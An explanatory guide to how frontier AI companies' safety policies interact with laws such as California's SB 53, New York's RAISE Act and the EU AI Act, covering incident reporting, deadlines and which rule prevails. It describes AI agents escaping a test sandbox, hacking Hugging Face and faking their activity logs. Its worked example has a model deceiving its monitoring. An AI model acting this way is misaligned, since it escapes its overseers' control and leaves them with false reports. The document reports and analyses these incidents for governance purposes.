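# When a frontier AI company's safety policy and outside rules conflict

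## Company safety policies and the outside rules that apply to them

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Each has written a frontier safety policy, in which it voluntarily states how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models, such as help with building a biological weapon. Each must also take account of external rules, meaning statutes, regulations, court orders, official codes and other requirements set by someone outside the company.

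Company safety policies and outside rules are often compatible, partly because legislators borrowed from the policies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a study of Anthropic's policy by the research institute GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. But companies often rewrite their policies, laws differ across jurisdictions, and a government may demand something that no company anticipated when writing its policy. A company can then be unable to both keep its commitments and obey the rules, for example when a rule forbids it to publish information it promised to publish.

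### What a frontier safety policy contains

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of a frontier AI safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic published its first that September. Sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish such policies, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies by December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards for models in use, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight state conditions under which the company would stop developing a model.

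A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk unless the company added protections. Under the policy, the company tests a model, compares the results with the threshold, and applies the safeguards for that level. If the safeguards are not ready, the company holds the model back to the extent that the policy commits it to.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which METR analysed, they fall into three groups: misuse, automation of machine-learning research, and misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions). To set a level, the company identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then the smallest set of capabilities it would need for each.

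OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two levels in each. A model at the "High" level could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI undertakes not to release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced that risk. "Critical" means a new kind of threat without precedent. Here OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release, so keeping the model inside the company is no longer enough. An internal Safety Advisory Group approves the accounts of possible harm from which the thresholds derive. (Axios reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that a revision was on the way, so anyone judging a later decision should check which edition applied.)

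The Critical level became relevant on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI made the announcement on that basis, without having established that Astra had those capabilities.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known types and one for novel types. The third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to commit sabotage that would make a later catastrophe substantially more likely. The fourth covers automated research. Anthropic would consider it met if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or if it observed or expected AI progress at double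 the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years did before, so models that had been improving by a factor of nine each year would improve by a factor of about 81.

Even this careful definition leaves much to judgement. Zinner (2026), in the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a securities filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic declared that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, in the technical report on its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the report concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's expected rate of progress. Outsiders can therefore seldom determine from a test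 score whether a company has crossed one of its own thresholds.

Anthropic has loosened its commitment to hold models back. In GovAI's summary, its original policy promised a pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The current promise depends on competitors. Anthropic commits to delay if it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one. The delay lasts until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make a strong case for safety, it also commits to delay until its own protections match theirs. In other circumstances it would "strongly consider" pausing but does not commit to it. Anthropic argues that if a careful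 company stops alone, less careful ones may set the pace.

A company can do more than its safety policy requires. Gupta reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next frontier model until January 2027. Anthropic presented the delay as voluntary.

Who decides also varies with the case. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report, the company's written assessment of its models' risks and how well its safeguards work. They also make the final decision on development and release. If they rely largely on the argument that the company's models add little to risks that other developers already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, must approve the report too. The board can change the policy after consulting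 the trust and doesn't need approval from any outside authority.

Anthropic's safety policy contains both the company's own plans and recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic states it cannot commit to following unilaterally. The targets in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a companion document on planned improvements, are "not hard commitments but rather public goals". A sentence from the policy may therefore be a promise, a goal or a recommendation, and Anthropic commits a breach only if it breaks a promise.

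### Two kinds of document that people confuse with it

A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model and sets conditions for sensitive uses. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?*, Anthropic's revised usage policy, effective November 2026, requires a human with authority to review and change the model's recommendations in high-risk health, legal and financial work. If a government department wants to use a model for a purpose the company forbids, its request conflicts with the usage policy, and the frontier safety policy may not be relevant, even when both sides talk about "safety".

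Confidentiality rules in employment contracts, agreements with outside evaluators and trade secret law determine what people with inside knowledge of the company may disclose. These rules affect the safety policy when the company has promised to publish something. Anthropic, for instance, promises to publish its risk reports but reserves the right to redact them.

### The outside rules in December 2026

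An external rule is binding if a public authority or a court can impose consequences on a company that breaks it. A voluntary commitment lacks that backing. A company can withdraw or rewrite one on its own, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, although it may lose the trust of customers, staff and legislators if it does.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the American statute most central to the argument. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, quotes its main provisions. The act applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of training. "Large" developers, those with gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, have stricter duties. They must publish a safety framework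 and comply with it, and must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has defended the revenue threshold as a way to spare smaller companies, but Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether it does.

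New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 companies are preparing for it but do not yet have to comply. Kodama and Chen describe it as close to the California law, but say it differs in two ways that matter in practice, by requiring developers to report incidents within 72 hours and to give more detail in their frameworks. Illinois also has a law on frontier safety frameworks, SB 315. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, counted three such state laws in August. Each state sets its own thresholds and dates, so a company cannot assume that California's figures apply in Illinois.

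According to Kodama and Chen, the EU AI Act's safety requirements bind every frontier company that has trained a model deployed in the EU using at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. They apply to general-purpose models, those that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, once the models pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

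The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI explains how a developer can meet those requirements. Signing is optional, but the Act applies either way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, so it must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act, and it may receive more requests for information from the AI Office. Signatories commit to evaluating their models and defining measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. They also commit to bringing in independent evaluators for new models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, and to reporting serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Kodama and Chen wrote that the European Commission would enforce these rules from August 2026.

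The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, has no such law behind it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI and President Trump signed it. The Associated Press reported that month, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to NDTV Profit's report of the same month, *'Robust Internal Control'*. Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the Accord "advocated" steps similar to Anthropic's own use of embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. The word "advocated" does not imply that the Accord requires those steps.

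| Rule | Whom it covers | Main duty | Force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers at 10²⁶ operations; framework duty only above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and comply with it; report incidents | Binding |
| EU AI Act | Developers at 10²⁵ operations with a model deployed in the EU | Assess and manage systemic risks | Binding |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Frontier developers, as the statute defines them | Safety framework | Enacted; dates and thresholds as the statute sets them |
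| RAISE Act (New York) | Frontier developers, much as in California | More detailed framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
| Code of Practice (EU) | Companies that sign | Evaluate models, secure them, report incidents | Optional to sign; a route to compliance with the AI Act |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Internal controls, external auditor, board committee | Voluntary |

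Some federal action fits none of these rows. In August 2026, Congress was still considering bills. By then, according to a legal commentary by Bullock, the White House had issued an executive order calling for a voluntary programme, under the National Security Agency, to test models for offensive cyber capabilities before release. ARI, an advocacy group that was arguing for legislation, claims that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If this is accurate, companies were obeying demands that did not appear in any published text.

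The rules also use the same terms to mean different things. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, European and voluntary rules up to June 2026, found continuing disagreement over key definitions and scope. For example, SB 53 gives "catastrophic risk" a statutory definition, while Anthropic uses the term in its plain meaning and deals with the statutory one elsewhere. A company can also follow its own policy and still fall short of the law because the two cover different risks. None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerns cyberattacks, but SB 53 requires large developers to address them, and the Code requires signatories to do so.

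### How a company's own words become a legal duty

SB 53 sets few requirements for how safe a model must be. It requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes, among other things, how it sets capability thresholds, protects its models from theft and works with third parties. The developer chooses most of the framework's content, but once the framework is published, California can penalise the developer for departing from it.

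Suppose a company's safety framework says that outside experts will test every new model before release. With a rival about to launch, the company releases a model without the test. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company engages third parties, but the company chose to add the promise to test every model. It has still broken California law by not following its framework, whether or not the model causes harm. If the company had made the promise only in a blog post, the duty to follow the framework would not have covered it.

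The largest companies publish a voluntary safety policy and a separate compliance framework, which a law or code requires and a regulator can hold them to. Kodama and Chen, by contrast, treat a developer's published safety policy and its SB 53 framework as more or less the same thing. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and meets its statutory duties in other documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May for SB 53 and the EU Code, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, including internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. A promise in a voluntary policy is generally enforceable only if the compliance framework repeats it or adopts it by reference.

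If a federal agency orders a company to do something that its voluntary safety policy rules out, the order conflicts with the company's own promise. If that promise is also part of the company's California framework, the order conflicts with a state statute too, and the company may face a penalty whether it obeys or refuses.

Anyone who has to settle such a dispute first needs to know whether the company can comply with both its safety policy and the outside rules. If it cannot, they also need to know which takes precedence and what the company, its evaluators and its employees may tell the public.

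## How to tell whether a policy and a rule really conflict

A company's safety policy and an outside rule directly conflict only if obeying the rule makes it impossible to follow the policy. Many apparent conflicts fail this test because the company could satisfy both. One can check by quoting the exact duty on each side, then looking for a course of action that meets both.

### Quoting the duties

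A reader can compare the two documents by copying from each the sentence that creates the duty and noting who must act, what they must do, by when, and with what exceptions. Summaries tend to drop the words that determine whether the duties conflict. For example, "New York requires a report within 72 hours" is true but omits the event that starts the 72 hours.

It is often harder to tell what a company's own policy requires than what the law requires. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including a pause in development. Some have since rewritten their frameworks, but in some circumstances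 Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. If a government ordered a company with such a promise to keep supplying a model, the company could consider a pause, decide against it and obey the order without breaking its promise.

Ambiguous wording can also produce a dispute about what the company promised. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 over its model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI maintained that it had complied and that a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in its Preparedness Framework. Testing each reading separately shows whether the conflict depends on the interpretation. If the conflict appears under only one reading, the parties have to settle the interpretation before asking which side prevails. The company can remove the ambiguity for future cases by amending its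 framework, and SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change with a justification.

### Five situations

| Situation | Example | Direct conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| The law requires more than the policy | The policy allows 30 days to report an incident; the law allows 15 | No: follow the law |
| The policy requires more than the law | The policy promises a public account of each incident; the law requires only a confidential report | No: follow the policy |
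| The law requires what the policy forbids | A court orders the company to hand over a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works; the policy forbids any transfer | Yes |
| The law forbids what the policy requires | The policy promises to publish test results; a secrecy order prohibits it | Yes |
| Two outside rules disagree | One country's regulator requires a full report; another country's law forbids sending it | Not between policy and rule |

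When one side only requires more than the other, the company can satisfy both by following the stricter requirement. For example, a report filed on day ten meets both a 15-day and a 30-day deadline. The company has to compare the documents requirement by requirement, because one may have the shorter deadline and the other the broader definition of an incident. It should also check that the looser rule is a minimum. If a law caps what a company may disclose, a policy that promises to disclose more than the cap conflicts with the law.

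If either the law or the policy requires what the other forbids, the company cannot comply with both and has to decide which takes precedence. It should first check whether either text contains an exception. For example, a promise to publish test results "except where the law forbids it" does not conflict with a secrecy order.

Two outside rules usually disagree only in strictness, and the company can again follow the stricter one. If the rules are incompatible, the company needs an exception or a decision from a court or regulator, because changing its own policy won't resolve the conflict. The EU Code of Practice, for example, requires signatories to give the European AI Office unredacted reports on each model's risks, except where national security laws that apply to them require redactions. An American company bound by such a law can therefore redact what it must keep secret and still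 comply with the Code.

### A worked example: reporting one incident

Suppose a developer's policy allows 30 days to report a serious incident, a figure invented for this example. The company operates in California and New York and has signed the EU Code. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its staff establish that one of its models, in ordinary use, deceived the company's monitoring and broke into another firm's servers. They judge that the episode demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The attack has injured nobody and puts nobody in imminent danger.

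The reporting deadlines in the three outside rules run from different events. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI policy documents as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), allows 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident but doesn't define discovery. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is more exact. It allows 72 hours from when the company determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has, so the company cannot gain time by delaying its formal finding.

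Under the EU Code, the reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonably likely causal link is enough. Kodama and Chen list periods of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

| Source of the duty | Who receives the report | Time allowed | Latest date in the example |
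|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. |
| EU Code | European AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 5 days | Saturday 6 March |
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Tuesday 16 March |
| Company policy | Whoever the policy names | 30 days | Wednesday 31 March |

The simplest timetable is to send all three official reports by 9 a.m. on 4 March, which the company can do before it finishes investigating. The two states ask for the incident's date, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The EU's initial report covers more, including the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. But act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that a company can report what it knows and note what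 information is missing.

Under the European process, the company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. If it filed its first report on 4 March and resolved the incident on 10 April, it would owe an update by 1 April and the final report by 9 June. California and New York allow amended reports but do not require them.

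A more dangerous incident would shorten the timetable. An imminent risk of death or serious physical injury would trigger a 24-hour deadline in both California and New York. If the model had seriously and irreversibly disrupted a power grid, the European report would be due on 3 March, a day before New York's.

The order of the deadlines also depends on when the company learns each fact. Suppose that on 1 March the staff know only that their model broke into the servers, and that they find evidence of the deception at 9 a.m. on 5 March. Until then, the company had no reason to think that the event met the states' definition, so New York's 72 hours end on 8 March and California's 15 days on 20 March. The European report is still due on 6 March, which is now the earliest deadline even though New York's reporting period is the shortest.

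None of this conflicts with the company's 30-day policy, which permits earlier reporting. But if the policy promises a report to the public, the official filings do not fulfil that promise, because both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and outsiders cannot use those laws to obtain them. To keep that promise, the company should publish its own account by 31 March, which the exemptions do not prevent. The policy and the law would conflict if the policy said that the company *will not* report until it has completed a 30-day investigation, because the law requires it to report sooner.

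A company that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, has no set number of days in which to report an incident. The EU AI Act's Recital 115, *Mandatory reporting of risk events*, calls for a report "without undue delay". Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* says the Commission published a template in November 2025 that companies can use to demonstrate compliance. A non-signatory that met the Code's deadlines would have a good argument that it had not delayed unduly, although the Act does not guarantee that meeting them is enough.

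### When the definitions differ

Deadlines are easy to reconcile once a company knows that an event is reportable, but the definitions of a reportable event cause more trouble. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois define "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm: death or injury from unauthorised access to a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A risk is catastrophic only if it involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

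The remaining category requires no injury, but it applies only if the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. The EU Code lists cyberattacks among the serious cybersecurity breaches that signatories must report. A signatory may therefore have to report an attack to the EU within five days without having to report it to California.

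A real attack exposed this gap in July 2026. During an internal test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Arnold and Llerena concluded that the state laws arguably did not require a report. The agents might have deceived OpenAI, and the test was not designed to elicit an attack on a real company. But because the attack caused limited financial damage and no injuries, they thought it hardest to show that it demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

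When Arnold and Llerena wrote, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR's investigators reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This strengthens the case for reporting by supporting a finding of deception, though not necessarily one of increased catastrophic risk. A company that decides an event is not reportable should record which condition it thinks is missing and reconsider when new facts bear on that condition. Under New York's rule, those facts could start the 72-hour reporting period.

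A decision that one statute does not require a report also does not change what other laws require. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging that the company had created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported. The state claims that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified.

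Reporting a doubtful case would have broken none of the three rules in the worked example. But Arnold and Llerena note that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent. OpenAI has itself asked California to widen the law. Its proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require monitoring of models being trained or evaluated for conduct that could breach a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information.

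### Clauses that prevent duplicate duties

When a developer owes several reports on one incident, SB 53's equivalence clause can reduce the duplication by letting compliance with a federal rule count as compliance with California's. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose if it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and its incident-reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's.

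A developer that wants to use the designated standard declares this to the office. It then counts as complying with California's reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal standard, even if that standard requires no report to California. If it falls short of the federal standard, it violates California law. An otherwise optional federal guidance document can therefore become enforceable against a company that chooses to rely on it.

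New York's clause works in much the same way, so the developer doesn't have to meet a second set of standards, except that it must send the state a copy of each federal report when it sends the original.

Both clauses take effect only once the state designates a federal standard, and they cover only incident reporting, so a developer still needs a published safety framework. Reports to other states or to the EU do not count under either clause. A report to California does not satisfy New York's act, which makes its duties "cumulative" with those under other laws.

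Some duplication is easier to avoid. Both states require a transparency report when a developer releases a new frontier model, and both allow the report to be part of a larger document, such as the system card that companies often publish with a model. One system card can satisfy both states if it contains everything each requires.

European financial firms already report major technology incidents under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act. According to Mondaq, the Commission's draft guidance would require them to file a further report under the AI Act only for incidents involving fundamental rights. That guidance does not cover general-purpose models with systemic risk, so a frontier developer cannot rely on it when reporting an incident with its own model.

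### Two common errors

A common error is to treat a burden as a conflict. For example, reporting an incident within 72 hours may take engineers away from containing it. Arnold and Llerena accept that this can be a problem, and suggest that laws could require only a simple notice at first where rapid reporting would interfere. But states currently require little more than a date and a brief summary, so a company would struggle to show that it could not both report the incident and contain the damage.

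A company can sometimes also satisfy both its policy and the law by leaving a market. The RAISE Act, for example, applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. If a state required companies offering a model there to do something that one company's policy forbids, that company could keep its model out of the state. It would lose revenue but break neither the law nor its policy. Leaving would not help if an order applied wherever the company operated. Paying a penalty does not satisfy both, because the company would still be choosing to break the law. This is true even if a large company would find SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation cheaper than complying.

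The other error is to treat a voluntary pledge as legally binding. Suppose several companies agree to keep the details of security incidents among themselves, and one of them then has an incident that California requires it to report. The agreement does not excuse the company from reporting it. The White House Accord is also nonbinding, as NPR notes, so a company cannot claim that the Accord legally compels it to abandon a promise in its safety policy. The company may have good reasons to do what the Accord's sponsors ask, but it is free to refuse.

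A pledge can have legal consequences even if the developer has left it out of its SB 53 framework. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that drops a pledge therefore needs to correct any published claim that it is still keeping the pledge.

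## Deciding which rule takes precedence

If a legitimate external rule directly conflicts with a company's safety policy, the company should normally follow the rule. A rule is legitimate if a body with authority made it by a proper procedure, published it and left it open to challenge. The company still has several lawful ways to reduce any harm it expects from obeying.

### The case for the external rule

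A statute takes precedence over a company's voluntary policy, which the company can rewrite whenever its board agrees. If a contrary policy released a company from the law, any business could exempt itself from any rule it disliked.

Directors also have a personal reason to obey the law. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are Delaware corporations, and Delaware's courts treat directors who knowingly cause a company to break the law as disloyal. In *Metro Communication v. Advanced Mobilecomm Technologies* (2004), the state's Court of Chancery held that those in charge of a company may not run it illegally even if they believe that will be profitable. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Disney* decision (2006) counted an intent to violate the law as bad faith, and *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) made good faith part of the duty of loyalty. *In re Massey Energy* (2011) concerned a mining company where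 an explosion had killed 29 miners. The Court of Chancery declined to stop the company's sale, but thought shareholders had a plausible claim that its leaders had knowingly put profit ahead of mine-safety law.

Delaware lets a company shield its directors from damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or knowingly breaking the law. Both AI companies are public benefit corporations, so their directors may weigh a public purpose against profit, but that status does not allow them to break the law for the public's good.

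The Delaware rule covers only knowing violations, so it does not cover directors who reasonably rely on legal advice that an order is void. The rule can also support a company's safety commitments, because directors who knowingly ignore a framework that SB 53 makes binding are causing the company to break the law.

In *Antitrust Suits by Targets of Tender Offers* (1982), Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued that managers have no general duty to obey regulatory laws when breaking them is profitable. They reasoned that the penalty indicates how much the legislature wants companies to spend on compliance, so a company that pays the fine owes nothing more. They excluded violence and other acts that are wrong in themselves.

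A fine can work as a price only if it reflects the expected harm. A violation of SB 53 that raised the chance of a billion-dollar disaster by one percentage point would cause $10 million in expected damage, ten times the maximum penalty, even before accounting for deaths or the chance that the violation goes undetected. Robert Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) distinguishes a price, which people pay to do something permitted, from a sanction for doing something forbidden. SB 53's penalty is a sanction, since the statute imposes duties on developers and does not offer payment as an alternative.

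The remaining argument is that people outside the company would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophic mistake, yet they have no vote on its board. Legislation gives them a say through representatives they can remove. OpenAI accepts this in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which states that democratic governments "must ultimately determine the rules". Thomas Christiano gives a philosophical basis for the idea in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), arguing that when people disagree about what justice requires, a democratic decision treats them as equals, and anyone who overrides it puts their own judgement above everyone else's. The argument is weaker across borders, because a model built in California could harm someone in Brazil who has no vote in California or US elections.

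### The case for the company's policy

A company might answer that it understands its models better than any legislature does. Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) shows why this could matter. It argues that an authority is normally legitimate over someone if that person would better act on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. A government can therefore have authority over one person but not another on the same subject. For example, Raz wrote that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety.

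Governments lag behind AI developers. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act and that regulators often lack the information they need. Khan (2026) gives an example from cybersecurity in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's proposal of the same name. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

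But a company that knows more than the regulator can still judge badly. Unlike a pharmacologist choosing her own medicine, it has a reason to deceive itself, because it profits from deciding to release a model. It also has to worry that less careful competitors will overtake it, as Anthropic's conditional promises to delay show. A law that binds every developer reduces that worry. The company may therefore make better decisions by following a common rule than by relying on its own judgement, which is the condition Raz set for legitimate authority.

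Raz also distinguished large mistakes from clear ones. In a sum of thirty numbers, an error of several thousand may go unnoticed until someone repeats the whole calculation. A tiny error can be obvious, such as a whole-number total when exactly one entry contains a fraction. People can recognize clear mistakes without redoing all of an authority's reasoning, so letting people disregard those mistakes need not defeat the purpose of having an authority. An order that names the wrong model is clearly mistaken, but a company's disagreement about how much risk is acceptable does not show a clear mistake, however strongly the company feels about it.

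Raz's critics make the company's position even harder to defend. Scott Hershovitz argued in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* (2003) that a democracy's legitimacy depends on how it makes decisions as well as on how good they are. Stephen Darwall objected in *Authority and Reasons* (2010) that having good reason to follow an expert does not give the expert a right to demand obedience. Both were writing about governments' authority, but their objections also apply to a company that claims the final word because of its expertise.

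Elizabeth Pollman's *Corporate Disobedience* (2019) offers a different defence. Pollman acknowledges the moral and social concerns about corporate lawbreaking, but argues that corporate law has overlooked its part in entrepreneurship and legal change. She and Jordan Barry had earlier described companies such as Uber and Airbnb, which built businesses where the law was unclear or unfavourable and campaigned to change it. Leo Strine and colleagues had taken a stricter position in *Loyalty's Core Demand* (2010), arguing that loyal directors may seek profit only by lawful means. Even if Pollman is right about innovation in general, her argument applies poorly to frontier AI, because nobody can recall a model's weights once copies have spread, whereas a city can order unlicensed taxis off its streets.

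The company has a better case for putting its own policy first if the outside rule is defective. It has no legal duty to obey an order that exceeds an official's powers. A rule that an industry has shaped for its own benefit is usually still valid law, but the public has had less say in it, so the democratic argument for following it is weaker. A company can obey such a rule while doing more than it requires.

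### Testing whether a rule is legitimate

| Question | Evidence to look for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Did the body have authority? | A statute or constitutional power that covers this rule | Officials cite no legal basis |
| Did it follow the proper procedure? | A vote, public consultation or court application, as the law requires | It skipped a required step |
| Can people read the rule? | A published text, or an order that a secrecy law allows | Officials apply criteria they will not disclose |
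| Did it give reasons? | Findings that connect the evidence to the requirement | The reasons have nothing to do with the risk |
| Can the company appeal? | Review by an independent court or tribunal | The official who made the order also decides the appeal |

A rule is easiest to refuse when its issuer lacked the authority to make it, although the company risks a court disagreeing. Other defects usually give the company grounds to challenge the rule while complying with it. American courts can set aside a federal agency's rule if the agency skipped a required procedure or acted arbitrarily. An agency also generally cannot penalise a company for breaking a rule that the agency was required to publish but did not, unless the company actually knew of the rule.

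An order can be legitimate even if it is secret and issued quickly. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court allowed a city to seize food that inspectors judged unfit without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. The same reasoning could support an emergency order against a dangerous model, though the order's claim to legitimacy would weaken the longer it lasted without review.

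Two recent federal actions show how a measure can pass some of these tests and fail others. In Executive Order 14365, published in December 2025, the president told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. He had authority to give that instruction, but he could not repeal a state statute by executive order. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed policy statement under which federal regulation would implicitly override conflicting state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC responded that the commission has no such power (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Neither action is a statute, so neither excuses a developer from complying with SB 53.

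Political pressure is weaker still. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a letter in which the White House told a Utah senator that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill on frontier AI. The bill died in the state senate, but if it had passed, no company could have cited the letter as a reason to disobey the law.

### Why the law sets a minimum

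A legitimate law usually sets minimum requirements for every company and leaves each free to do more. A company that tests its models more often than the law requires does not undermine the legislature's authority. It can also change its policy within weeks to address a new danger.

The origin of American frontier laws is another reason to treat them as minimum requirements. CSIS found that state bills mirroring existing industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed. If companies did only what the statutes require, their future practices would go no further than those of a few past years.

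A company that exceeds the legal minimum must still do so by lawful means. For example, an agreement among competitors to delay their models could raise antitrust questions even if each could lawfully delay alone.

### The order of responses

A company facing a direct conflict should start with the response that departs least from both the law and its safety policy. It should move to a response that departs further only if the earlier ones are unavailable or would leave a severe risk in place.

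1. Comply and add safeguards. This is right when the rule is legitimate and the company can reduce the risk in another way.
2. Seek an exemption. The company needs a regulator with power to grant one and an alternative that serves the rule's purpose. Applying does not suspend the duty to comply.
3. Comply under protest. This suits a rule that the company believes to be mistaken or invalid, if obeying it for now would do limited and reversible harm. The company records its objection in writing and, where the law allows, tells the public that it has departed from its policy.
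4. Challenge the rule in court. The company needs a credible legal argument, such as a lack of authority. If serious harm would come before the judgment, it should ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime.
5. Withdraw from the activity. This is justified if every way of obeying would create a severe risk and the law leaves the company free to stop.
6. Disobey. Only grave and irreversible harm to other people could justify this, and only after the lawful options have failed or when there is no time to use them.

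The company can combine some of these, for example by complying under protest while it sues. It does not usually have to break a rule to contest it. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), the Supreme Court let drug companies challenge a labelling rule before anyone enforced it, because they would otherwise have had to choose between costly compliance and the risk of serious penalties.

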